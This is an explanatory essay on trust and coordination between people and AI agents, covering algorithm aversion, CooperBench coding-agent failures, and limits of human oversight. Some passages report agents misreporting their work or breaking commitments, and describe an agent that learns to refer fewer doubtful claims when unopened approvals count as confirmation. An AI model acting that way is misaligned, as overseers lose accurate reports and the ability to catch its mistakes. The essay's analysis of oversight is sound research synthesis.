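People sometimes abandon an algorithm even after seeing that it has a better record than a person. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named this behaviour. Participants saw forecasts by a statistical algorithm, a person, both or neither, and then chose whether the algorithm's or the person's future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the algorithm's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

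Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found a preference in the other direction, known as algorithm appreciation. As Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, describe the result, people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought the same advice came from a person. This held for visual estimates, geopolitical and business forecasts, and social judgements. Researchers usually measure the weight by asking for an estimate before and after the advice:

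`weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)`

If a handler estimates a repair at $4,000, sees the agent's figure of $6,000 and settles on $5,000, the handler has given the agent's advice a weight of 0.5. If the same figure from a colleague moves the handler only to $4,600, the colleague's advice has a weight of 0.3.

The two findings are compatible because the participants had different information. Logg and colleagues' participants judged advice without first seeing the algorithm fail, so they had to rely on their general expectations of algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had already seen the algorithm make mistakes. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) notes that participants in the earlier research had no preference between a human and an algorithmic adviser when they knew nothing about either's performance.

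Reliance on a partner also has more room to drop when it starts high. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, a poorer record reduced people's reliance on GPT-5 far more than their reliance on a human adviser, but they still followed GPT-5 at least as often as they followed the person. A sharp drop in reliance after an error therefore doesn't by itself show aversion.

Han and Ko looked for both effects among Korean adults who had invested in funds. In their first experiment, 189 people read identical investment recommendations from either certified experts or an AI adviser. They trusted the AI more, at 4.79 out of 7 against 4.44 for the experts, and were more willing to rely on it. In the second experiment, 294 people received advice in three rounds. For some, the second recommendation lost money, and their trust fell well below that of people whose advice stayed accurate.

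Han and Ko interpret this as an acute sensitivity to AI errors. But their second experiment included both human and AI advisers, and the type of adviser made no significant difference to how trust changed between rounds. The drop looks more like a reaction to losing money in general than to losing it because of an AI. Trust in AI also doesn't always decline with experience. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, trust declined over one series of cases and stayed fairly stable over another.

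People can even blame an algorithm less than a person for the same mistake. Longoni and colleagues cite research by Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, *When Algorithms Fail*, in which consumers responded less negatively to a brand when an algorithm rather than a person had caused harm, because they held the algorithm less responsible. This is consistent with algorithm aversion, because a claimant may blame the agent less than the handler for wrongly refusing a claim and still expect the agent to do it again.

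### From one AI to all of them

When one AI fails, people also expect less of other AI systems. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, each in a different setting, in which people generalised more broadly from an AI's error than from a comparable human error. They seem to do this because they regard AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes.

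Longoni and colleagues had already measured a similar effect in 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In a typical study, people read that an algorithm or a person working for one US state had miscalculated benefits. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely another algorithm or another person working for a different state was to miscalculate them too.

| Participants and what they read | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail |
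|---|---|---|
| Representative US sample | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Technology workers, reading about false accusations of benefit fraud | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Online workers, told that 35–40% of such calculations are wrong | 5.44 | 4.77 |
| A second group of online workers, told the same | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| The same, also told that the algorithms (or people) have little in common | 4.64 | 4.45 |

The gap was between half a point and one point, but it shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.19 points when the researchers told participants that the algorithms had little in common. Longoni and colleagues conclude that people see algorithms as more similar to one another than humans are. Participants' scores on a test of knowledge about AI made no difference.

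Participants gave all these ratings after the failure, so part of the gap could reflect a belief they already held that algorithms were worse at the job. The last row makes that less likely, since the extra information should not have changed such a belief. However, participants read that the algorithms were so different that it would be hard to group them together, which comes close to telling them how to answer.

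*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports two experiments on deliberate wrongdoing, in which an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person, installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. In the first experiment, with 720 participants, this made people rate assistants of the same kind as more likely to act immorally. The rating rose from 2.74 to 3.93 out of 7 for chatbots and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human assistants, and the two increases didn't differ significantly.

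In the second experiment, the assistant was named Ezal, and 684 participants judged AIs in general and humans in general. Ezal's behaviour lowered their opinion of AIs when Ezal was an AI, but did not lower their opinion of humans when Ezal was a person. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. It may be reasonable, because participants had met thousands of people, so one more bad example should hardly change their opinion of humans, whereas most had much less experience of AI.

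Whether the insurance office should generalise depends on what the two systems share. Another copy of the same agent will very probably have the same fault. Longoni and colleagues point out that government agencies buy their systems from different contractors or build their own, so those systems are unlikely to be similar. But today's agents are often similar even when they have different brand names. *We're All Wrong in the Same Places*, a blog post, describes a comparison of more than 350 AI models. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and the best models did so most often.

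So one supplier's failure is some evidence about another's product, but the 60% doesn't show how often a second model fails where the first one did. The manager can find that out by giving the burst-pipe claim to the other agent, which is quicker and more informative than reasoning about AI in general.

Longoni and colleagues also found that people stopped generalising from an algorithm's failure when a person would make the final decision. Participants rated the chance of another failure at 5.39 for an algorithm alone, 4.60 for a person alone and 4.30 for an algorithm assisting a person. That confidence is justified only if the person notices the algorithm's mistakes.

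### Teachers who distrusted AI and followed it

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether professionals correct an AI's mistake as readily as a colleague's. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one student exercise, a list of which answers were right and wrong, and a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had. The mark was always wrong. Half of the teachers saw work that deserved 8, and the other half saw work that deserved 2.

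The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair mark. A teacher who kept the 5 would be three points off.

| The mark of 5 was | Average distance from the fair mark, colleague's mark | Average distance, AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought the mark came from an AI. The raw difference is 14%, rising to 22% after adjusting for differences between teachers such as age, subject and region. The effect is modest, at 0.2 or 0.3 of a mark, but the checklist made the fair mark easy to work out, so the label should have made no difference.

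For lenient marks, the difference between the labels was not statistically significant. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but a combined analysis found that the label mattered more when the mark was harsh. Teachers also corrected less of the error when it favoured the student, whoever had made it.

On a scale from −5 to 5, these teachers rated the AI marker below the human one for ability, fairness and other qualities, by around two points in the lenient case and by less in the harsh one. Their average willingness to let AI grade students was −1.03. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou said in an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026).

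Why they deferred is less clear. Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness made the AI look competent, and calculate that perceived ability accounts for 73% of the effect. That calculation assumes the AI label raised teachers' opinion of the marker's ability, but they describe teachers as rating the AI less able than the colleague in both cases. Teachers also gave the ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying their choice. Perhaps a teacher can think an AI judges students poorly but applies the marking scheme strictly, and so assume there was a reason for a low mark.

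In the insurance office, a harsh mark corresponds to a wrong refusal or an underpayment. If a survey shows that the handlers distrust the agent, a manager who assumes they check its refusals carefully could be badly wrong. It would be safer to have them review some refusals that the auditor knows are mistaken and count how many they overturn.

Stated trust and behaviour also differed in a study where no teammate made a mistake. In *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, Georganta and Ulfert (2024) asked 127 people to imagine that either an AI or a person was joining their team as a data analyst. They rated the AI as less trustworthy than the person and felt less of an emotional bond with it, but their choices about how the team should handle two situations showed no less trust in the AI. The team was imaginary, so these choices had no consequences for them.

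Telling people to be suspicious of an AI's advice doesn't reliably improve results. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, researchers told some participants to remain sceptical and check every piece of the AI's advice. This improved their joint performance with the AI in only one of four experiments and made it very slightly worse overall.

### Apology, explanation and demonstrated change

An apology should restore trust only as far as it makes another mistake less likely or easier to foresee. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compares rote, empathic and explanatory apologies by chatbots. In one example, a chatbot assumes that a woman would be interested in teaching. The explanatory apology attributes the assumption to stereotypes in the chatbot's training data, which at least warns the user where similar mistakes might occur. A bare "I'm sorry" gives no such warning. From a person, it may still be a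 sign that they have noticed the mistake and will take more care, but an AI agent can say the same and then repeat the mistake in its next session.

In Han and Ko's three-round experiment, some participants read an explanation after the losing recommendation. It covered the decline of the biotech sector, interest rates and the risk of concentrating investments. Their trust recovered significantly more between the second and third rounds than the trust of participants who received no explanation.

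| What happened in round 2 | Trust in round 1 | Trust in round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice, then an explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| Bad advice, no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 |
| Accurate advice | 4.60 | 4.88 |

However, the groups with and without an explanation ended up with almost the same level of trust. They also began at about the same level, so the larger recovery must come mainly from lower ratings in the second round. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that explanations leave people more trusting in the end, and better evidence that one bad recommendation does little lasting damage to trust when good advice follows, at least in a short exercise with imaginary money.

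Evidence that an algorithm can learn may do more to preserve reliance. Longoni and colleagues cite research by Benedikt Berger and colleagues (2021), who found that people's reliance fell further after an algorithm's error than after a person's, unless the algorithm could learn. According to *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, giving people even a little control over an imperfect algorithm also reduces aversion to it. But a handler who can adjust the agent's figures may feel better about the agent even if it hasn't improved.

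A manager can check whether a correction worked more easily with an agent than with a person. After correcting the instructions, the manager can test the agent the same afternoon on old burst-pipe claims that the auditor has settled. In the example above, a misunderstanding would make the agent get every such claim wrong, so one right answer would rule it out. A real fault might affect only some of the claims, so the manager would need a larger sample to rule that out. The manager can't test the handler this way so soon, because someone who has just been told about burst pipes will be looking for them.

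### How distrust spreads in a team

When an AI catches a person's mistake, others may trust that person less without trusting the AI more. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a simulated human adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course. Then either the adviser found the problem, with or without an AI's help, or an AI monitoring the conversation flagged it. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

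Participants who saw the mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use the adviser again. Those who saw the AI correct it didn't trust the AI significantly more. Trust in the adviser fell least when the AI monitored automatically, but the differences between the versions could be due to chance. If the same thing happens in the insurance office, handlers have a reason to dislike an agent that corrects them in front of claimants, even when the correction is right.

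Distrust can also spread between teammates. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams where a human or AI teammate spread trust in or distrust of an AI teammate. Participants were more likely to adopt a teammate's opinion when they considered that teammate trustworthy. Interviews can't measure how large the effect is.

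Listening to a reliable colleague is sensible, but it is easy to count the same mistake more than once when several colleagues report it. Suppose a handler has checked 50 of the agent's decisions and found three wrong, or 6%. Three colleagues then each complain about a wrongly refused claim. If the handler counts three new mistakes, the agent's error rate appears to be 6 out of 53, or 11%. If all three complaints were about the same claim, it is 4 out of 51, or 8%. Even 8% is too high, because colleagues don't report the claims the agent got right. A shared log that lists each mistake once, next to the number of decisions checked, would prevent both errors.

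## Coordination between people and agents

A claims handler and an agent can both judge claims well, trust each other about as much as they should, and still mishandle a claim they share. Suppose the handler tells a claimant by phone that a missing receipt can wait until Friday. On Wednesday the agent refuses the claim because the receipt is missing. The agent read the file correctly, but it refused a sound claim because nobody had told it about the call.

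### What joint work needs

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, described what people need in order to work together and asked what it would take for machines to join in. The partners have to commit to working together, which Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact. They also need common ground, meaning shared knowledge and assumptions, and must be able to predict and redirect one another.

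People maintain common ground by checking it. *Grounding in communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how people in conversation try to establish that they have been understood. During an Army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, an important event appeared on a large shared display, and the brigade commander called a staff member to make sure they had seen it. Experienced teams also know who knows what, which *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* calls transactive memory, so they take questions to the right person, but groups are still bad at using information that only one member has. An agent won't know about a telephone call unless someone records it in the file or in the agent's notes.

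Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) argue in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* that predictability depends on common ground. People build it by working together for a long time, and organisations with high staff turnover compensate for its absence with written procedures. People also predict a colleague by imagining what they would do in the same situation. This has worked poorly with machines, and the uneven abilities of language models are a good reason to think it still does. An agent that adapts to its user may be even harder to predict, and an update can invalidate what the user has learned about it.

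Commitments between people are mostly unspoken. Drivers expect each other to follow the rules of the road, and someone rushing a passenger to hospital may turn on the hazard lights to warn others not to rely on this. Aircraft automation has often given no such warning. It can compensate for ice on a wing without telling the crew, who find out only when it reaches its limits and they have to take over. Alarms set at a fixed threshold tend to go off too early or too late. An agent built on a language model can write that it is in difficulty, but only if it recognises the difficulty, and most agents are poor at spotting their own failures.

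People redirect each other by interrupting. Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argue in *How to make automated systems team players* that users must be able to see what an automated agent is doing and will do next, and to change its course when necessary. New instructions can reach every copy of an agent at once, but an agent may not read them until it has finished its current task, which may be too late. The agent also needs a way to redirect the person it works with, for example when a claims handler is about to pay a claim twice.

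Coordination takes time, and Klein and colleagues include controlling its cost among their ten challenges. If the handler spent three minutes updating the agent on each of 1,000 claims, it would cost $3,000 at $1 a minute, as much as 15 mistakes at $200 each. Partners with limited time are therefore right to leave some things unsaid, though it is hard to know which.

In 2004, Klein and colleagues saw no existing or foreseeable machine that could fully take part in a Basic Compact, though they imagined that future agents might do so the way a young child or a novice does. Agents can now discuss a plan in ordinary language, which removes one obstacle. Experiments with coding agents show how much difference this makes.

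### Two agents, one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) consists of 652 tasks built from 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents must add different features to the same program. Each agent sees only its own assignment and works in its own copy of the program, but can message the other at any time. When both have finished, software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The researchers showed that the features are compatible by writing a version of each program that contains them all. However, in 77% of the tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict.

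For comparison, a single agent did both features. GPT-5 succeeded on about 48% of the tasks alone and 28% in pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 47% to 26%. Adjusted for difficulty, the average loss across five models was 41%. (The paper's abstract gives a loss of 30%, and its introduction about 50% for the two leading models.)

The agents used up to a fifth of their steps to communicate, yet they did no better than pairs that couldn't exchange messages. Messages did reduce conflicting edits, which occurred 29% of the time in pairs that sent a plan in the first turn, compared with 51% for the rest. But changes that merge without conflict can still fail to work together.

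Khatua and colleagues read 50 of the failures closely and assigned each a cause.

| Cause | What went wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | One agent explained what it was doing, and the other acted as if it weren't | 42% |
| Commitment | An agent didn't do what it had promised | 32% |
| Communication | The agents didn't exchange the information they needed, for example because a question went unanswered | 26% |

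These shares represent 21, 16 and 13 failures, so the order could easily change in a larger sample.

One failure involved Jinja2, which produces web pages from templates. Two agents each had to add an option to a Jinja2 function that sorts a list into groups, such as users by city. The first agent's option, off by default, would treat "CA" and "ca" as different cities. The second agent's option would reverse the order of the groups. Both options belonged in the same few lines of code. The agents exchanged ten messages, totalling more than 3,000 words, and agreed who would edit which lines. To avoid a conflict, the second agent put both options in its own version, and then reported that the first option was on by default. The first agent had earlier stated the correct default, but neither agent noticed the discrepancy, and the task failed. According to Khatua and colleagues, a single message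 that spelled out the setting would have prevented this.

CooperBench tests agents working with other agents. The researchers theorize that the same abilities matter when an agent works with a person. They didn't give the tasks to pairs of human programmers, who might also have struggled under these conditions. The size of the loss is therefore weak evidence about mixed teams.

Some of the causes should also apply when a handler works with an agent, because they need only one faulty partner. An agent that reports work it hasn't done will mislead a handler as readily as it misleads another agent, and an agent that ignores a partner's plans will probably ignore a handler's. Other failures should be rarer, because a handler can open the claim file, whereas neither coding agent could look at the other's copy or test the merged program. A handler is also likely to ask again if a question goes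 unanswered. However, few handlers would read 3,000 words from an agent about one claim.

### Agents that work for different people

The models in CooperBench date from 2025. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in November 2026 and still found large losses. Its agents work for two different developers and don't know about each other unless someone tells them, whereas the agents in CooperBench know from the start that they are teammates.

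In complementary tasks, the agents' work has to fit together. For example, one agent might write a function that returns a list while the other expects a dictionary, so each half looks fine but the combination fails. In contradictory tasks, both agents have to change the same code, and combining two correct solutions doesn't work, although there is a solution that satisfies both developers. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests.

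| Arrangement | Contradictory (50 tasks) | Complementary (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, aware of each other | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, with messages and each other's requests | 56% | 83% |
| One agent after the other | 54% | 77% |

Knowing that another agent existed made no statistically significant difference. Working in turn recovered much of the loss and used about as much computation as working at the same time. The pattern was similar with three other models, each tested in two coding tools. On contradictory tasks, these models averaged 60% when agents worked alone, 19% when they worked at the same time and 60% when they worked in turn.

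The two studies disagree about why messages help so little. Khatua and colleagues found that many messages were vague, repetitive or false. In Mediratta and colleagues' experiment, 88% of conversations about contradictory tasks dealt with the code in dispute, and 59% reached a concrete agreement. But agents left about a third of the messages unread, and read fewer than a quarter before they began editing, because they mainly checked for them at the start and end of a turn. Even pairs that agreed on a sound design could fail, for instance when each left the merging to the other. Newer models may write better messages, but the comparison doesn't prove it because the tasks also differed.

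Agents that knew each other's requests usually agreed on which of them would own the disputed code. Those that agreed succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for those that didn't. Agreement may be easier to reach on easier tasks, so it may not explain the whole difference.

When agents work in turn, the second may undo the first one's work. This happened in 23% of hand-offs on contradictory tasks. Surprisingly, it was more common when the second agent could see a history of the first one's edits. Agents with the history often seem to have treated those edits as someone else's failed attempt at the task they had been assigned, while agents without it were more likely to accept the edits as part of the program. People who edit a file before passing it to an agent might therefore benefit from recording the reason for each change along with the change.

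Mediratta and colleagues selected tasks that require coordination, so their results don't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary work. They also point out that taking turns is impractical when hundreds of developers share a program. But an insurance office with one handler and one agent on each file could let only one of them change the file at a time.

Another remedy is to record agreements and have software enforce them, so that partners don't have to remember them. In *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents record what their part of a program will provide to the others. Software compares the finished work with the record and rejects it if they don't match. If an agreement changes, agents that depend on it can't finish until they have read the new version. The software also shows agents other agents' findings when they open the relevant code. Teams using this system passed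 28.2% more tests on average than teams that exchanged ordinary messages, and 10.6% more than a single agent. The experiment tested the whole system, so the gain can't be attributed to the checks alone.

The insurance office could similarly have the handler enter Friday as the deadline for the missing receipt, and have the claims system block any refusal before then. The agent then couldn't break the promise, even if it never read the handler's note.

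### How agents judge their partners

Agents also have to decide how far to rely on people. The insurance agent might pass a claim to the handler, accept the handler's repair estimate, or spend time checking it. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, October 2026) presents 324 scenarios that test such decisions. In each one, a language model makes three decisions in a row about one or more simulated partners, such as whether to delegate, check or help. The instructions give every cost and probability, so the best choice at each step can be calculated.

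In one scenario, the model has three jobs to complete, of types X, Y and X. It can delegate each job to a partner for free or pay for a backup that always succeeds. The partner has a 70% chance of being good at X and an independent 70% chance of being good at Y. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a poor one 30%, so the partner has a 72% chance of succeeding at the first job. Failure costs 4, 8 and 12 on the three jobs, and the backup costs 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5. After the first job, a software change may alter how good the partner is at X.

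Delegating the first job has an expected cost of 0.28 × 4 = 1.12, which is less than the backup's 1.8. Delegating it also shows how the partner performs. If the partner succeeds, the chance of success on the last job is 73.5%, allowing for the software change. Delegating the last job then has an expected cost of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, which is less than the backup's. If the partner fails, the chance is 51%, and the backup is better. A model that uses the backup for the first job gets no evidence about the partner, and its best choice for the last job is to use the backup again.

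| First decision | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 1.12 | 2.24 | 3.27 | 6.63 |
| Use the backup | 1.80 | 2.24 | 3.50 | 7.54 |

Delegating first saves 0.91 altogether. Of this, 0.68 comes from the first job itself and 0.23 from what the model learns about its partner.

GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 96.9% of the scenarios. The other six models ranged from 56.5% (Qwen3.8 27B) to 81.5% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). Some of the gap comes from answers formatted in a way the scoring program couldn't read. Each one ended the scenario and counted as an error, so Qwen and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never reached many of the later decisions.

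A common mistake was to buy tests that weren't worth the fee. In 74 scenarios, the model could test a partner before the work began, and in 32 of these the best choice was not to. Sol never bought an unnecessary test. The other six models bought 108 in total, and Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of the 32 scenarios. Sixty-one of the 108 tests would have been useless even if they were free, because the result couldn't improve any later decision. In the scenario above, testing the partner's skill at Y just before the last job would be useless for this reason, since skill at Y gives no information about skill at X.

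The models that checked too much could also miss lower-cost ways to learn. In 15 scenarios, the best first move had a slightly higher immediate cost but revealed more about the partner. In one scenario, a model could reserve both of two advisers' routes at an expected cost of 1.837 or use one adviser's route at 1.860. Reserving both shows only whether at least one route worked, while using one shows whether that adviser was right, which lowers the expected cost of all three steps from 9.28 to 8.68. Sonnet 5 made the more informative choice in only one of the 15 scenarios. Yet when Chu and Huang offered similar information as an explicit audit in seven related scenarios, Sonnet 5 bought the audit every time. How often an agent checks its partner is therefore a poor measure of how well it judges that partner.

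For 24 other scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probability that the partner was in each possible state. Claude Haiku 4.5 then corrected six of its decisions but got five others wrong that it had previously got right. Its errors seem to come partly from difficulty turning a belief into a decision, much like those of the people who kept following an adviser they had rated as unreliable.

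Real colleagues don't have published success rates. An AI agent working with an insurance claims handler would have to estimate from a few dozen claims how well the handler assesses water damage, and the handler would never tell it what a mistake costs. The benchmark doesn't test this, so even Sol's near-perfect score doesn't show that it would judge a person's ability well.

### Whether it matters who gives the advice

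An agent's response to advice might also depend on whether it is said to come from a person or an algorithm, not just on its quality. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, gave language models two tests that psychologists had used to study algorithm aversion in people. In the first, eight models from 2024 rated their trust in a human expert and an algorithm for 27 tasks, from flying a plane to recommending music. All eight rated the human expert higher on average, by 5 to 31 points out of 100.

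In the second test, the models saw ten predictions each from a human expert and an algorithm, along with the right answers, and bet $100 on one of them. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human was the better predictor in half of the trials, so a model that followed the evidence would have backed the human and the algorithm equally often. On two of the six tasks, the models backed the algorithm about 70% of the time, even though they had earlier expressed more trust in people.

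Most of this pattern had disappeared when Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026 with GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 models. The average trust ratings were almost equal, although the models now rated the algorithm above the human more often than the reverse. The models mostly bet on the better performer. In the researchers' statistical estimates, the chance that a smaller language model would bet on the human when the human was better rose from about 31% to 93%. A slight preference for algorithms may remain, but the evidence for it is borderline.

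In *Human aversion?*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had GPT-4 combine two numerical predictions into one, and measured how close the result was to each. Labelling a prediction as human reduced its weight by between 1.2 and 2.5 points out of 100, compared with leaving its source unknown. This effect is small. If a handler estimates a repair at $4,000 and an algorithm estimates it at $6,000, reducing the handler's weight from 50 to 48.5 moves the combined estimate from $5,000 to $5,030.

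In Feng and colleagues' estimates, GPT-4's extra penalty for a given error was about the same whether the prediction was labelled as a human's or an algorithm's, and slightly larger for the algorithm. These estimates don't support their conclusion that GPT-4 punished human errors more severely. When both predictors made large errors, GPT-4 gave human predictions less weight without reporting significantly less trust in them. GPT-4 is now old, but an office that wants to know how its agent treats the handler's advice should still measure what the agent does with that advice rather than rely on the trust it reports. The office can do this easily by giving the agent the same estimate under different labels.

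### When both partners misjudge each other

These experiments test one side at a time. In a mixed team, the handler and the agent form beliefs about each other at the same time and act on them, so two decisions that are each sensible can together produce a bad result.

Suppose 200 claims come with invoices from unfamiliar garages, and 10% of the invoices are false. Paying on a false invoice costs the office $200. Either partner can call the garage, which costs $6 and exposes 90% of false invoices. By the checking rule, a call is worth $18 if the other partner hasn't called and $1.80 if they have, so only the first call is worth making. The table is based on the assumption that the two calls miss false invoices independently.

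| What each partner believes | Calls per claim | Cost of calls | Cost of missed false invoices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrongly believe the other is calling | 0 | $0 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Both know which of them is calling | 1 | $1,200 | $400 | $1,600 |
| Both wrongly believe the other isn't calling | 2 | $2,400 | $40 | $2,440 |

Here, too much trust on both sides harms the office more than too little. The opposite could be true if mistakes did less harm or calls were more burdensome.

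More accurate beliefs don't necessarily solve the problem. If both partners discover that nobody has been calling, both may start, and the office moves from the first row of the table to the last. If they then discover the duplication, both may stop. They lack an agreement about whose job it is, which the more successful pairs of coding agents had. The office can create one by assigning the task to one partner.

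A misjudgement can also prevent people or agents from seeing the evidence that would correct it. An agent whose notes describe the handler as weak on water damage may keep those claims for itself, so it never sees the handler get one right. The backup in Chu and Huang's scenario has this drawback. A handler who wrongly distrusts the agent and redoes its work, however, can discover the mistake by comparing the two results.

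Excessive trust is harder to detect because it can look like agreement. If the handler approves the agent's decisions without opening the files, and the agent's notes count every approval as confirmation that it was right, the agent has a reason to refer fewer doubtful claims. The handler may then take the drop in referrals as a sign that the agent is improving. The agent is wrong on 24% of claims with handwritten invoices, yet after 200 such claims its notes could show 200 approvals and no corrections. To prevent this, the claims system could record whether the handler opened the file before approving, and the agent could ignore approvals where the handler didn't.

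## Oversight by people and by other AI systems

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a research seminar on human oversight, requires oversight to be deliberate. Oversight is effective by its standard only if it makes harm rarer or less severe, including harm that people cause by stepping in. A handler who approves 200 decisions without opening a single file is nominally overseeing the agent but does not meet this standard.

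Relying on a human overseer means assuming that the overseer sees the relevant work, can recognise a mistake in it, stays attentive, and can act before the mistake does harm. The overseer stops a mistake only if all four are true of it. If each were true of 90% of the agent's mistakes, independently of the others, the overseer would stop about 66% of them.

Pan and colleagues studied 86 AI agent systems in real use and found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

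### Seeing the work and recognising a mistake

A handler normally sees the agent's decision and a short justification. If the agent overlooked a page of the file, the justification may be just as convincing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing results alone, so they need to follow the work as it happens. This makes sense for an agent that can send money or delete records, but it takes far more of the overseer's time. The agent's written reasoning could help, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that visible reasoning is becoming less informative about what AI systems are doing.

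Even an overseer who sees everything may not recognise a mistake. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it works properly. If the system weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

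The insurance office is in this position, since its handler makes 100 mistakes and its agent makes 60. The handler can still be a useful checker, because noticing that a decision cites the wrong policy is easier than deciding the claim from scratch. But when the two disagree, the handler will often be wrong.

Fluent answers make mistakes harder to recognise. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 1,042 questions to 15 language models. The best model got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness when writing its own answers. Scores for relevance and correctness were negatively correlated (−0.46), so a relevant answer wasn't a sign of a correct one. Only about half of the legal rules the models cited were correct, and some didn't exist. The models had no internet access,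 so a tool that looks up the law should do better. A lawyer could check the citations, but a member of the public might not know how.

Overseers can also lose the knowledge they need. Bainbridge pointed out that people remember what they use, and worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. A handler who has spent years deciding burst-pipe claims can recognize an unusual one, but someone who has only approved the agent's decisions may not. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift. The office could similarly have its handlers decide some claims before seeing the agent's answer.

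*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues against treating people's variability only as a weakness to control, because many safety measures work only when people adapt them to the situation. A claims handler who departs from routine for an unusual claim makes the office less consistent, but may also be why the office gets that claim right.

### Staying attentive when mistakes are rare

Bainbridge, citing experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person can't stay effective for more than about half an hour when watching a display on which very little happens. A handler who spends 15 minutes checking each claim will come across one of the agent's mistakes about every four hours. On the office's low-risk claims, where the agent is wrong 1.5% of the time, reaching one takes nearly 17 hours of checking. Reading a claim file is more varied than watching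 a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply exactly, but the handler's careful checking will still rarely turn up a mistake.

People also become less willing to report something when it is rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling images missed a larger share of targets when fewer images contained one. In one study, individuals missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the images contained a target. Training may not prevent this. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) cites research by Wolfe and colleagues showing that newly trained airport screeners also miss rare targets.

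Pooling several people's judgements usually reduced errors, but not when individuals missed more than half of the targets, because a majority vote strengthens whichever answer most people give. If seven people each have a 55% chance of missing a target, the majority misses it 61% of the time.

Part of this effect is a sensible response to the odds. Suppose a mismatched date appears in 70% of the claims the agent gets wrong and 10% of those it gets right. If half of all decisions were wrong, a mismatched date would mean an 88% chance of a mistake. The chance falls to 31% with an error rate of 6%, and to 10% with an error rate of 1.5%. A handler who overturns only decisions that are probably wrong will therefore let the decision stand at both of the lower error rates. It would be better to look more closely, because both chances are well above the 4.3% at which a $15 check pays for itself when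 a mistake costs $500.

An office could also plant claims it knows are wrong, so that handlers see mistakes more often. Bainbridge thought it unwise to make the computer itself fail more often, because the operator would stop trusting it. Planted claims avoid some of that loss of trust if the handlers know about the practice. But the people labelling images raised more false alarms as targets became more common, so handlers might overturn more of the agent's correct decisions as well as catch more of its mistakes.

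### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. People show this bias when they overlook problems that the system fails to flag, or when they act on its incorrect advice.

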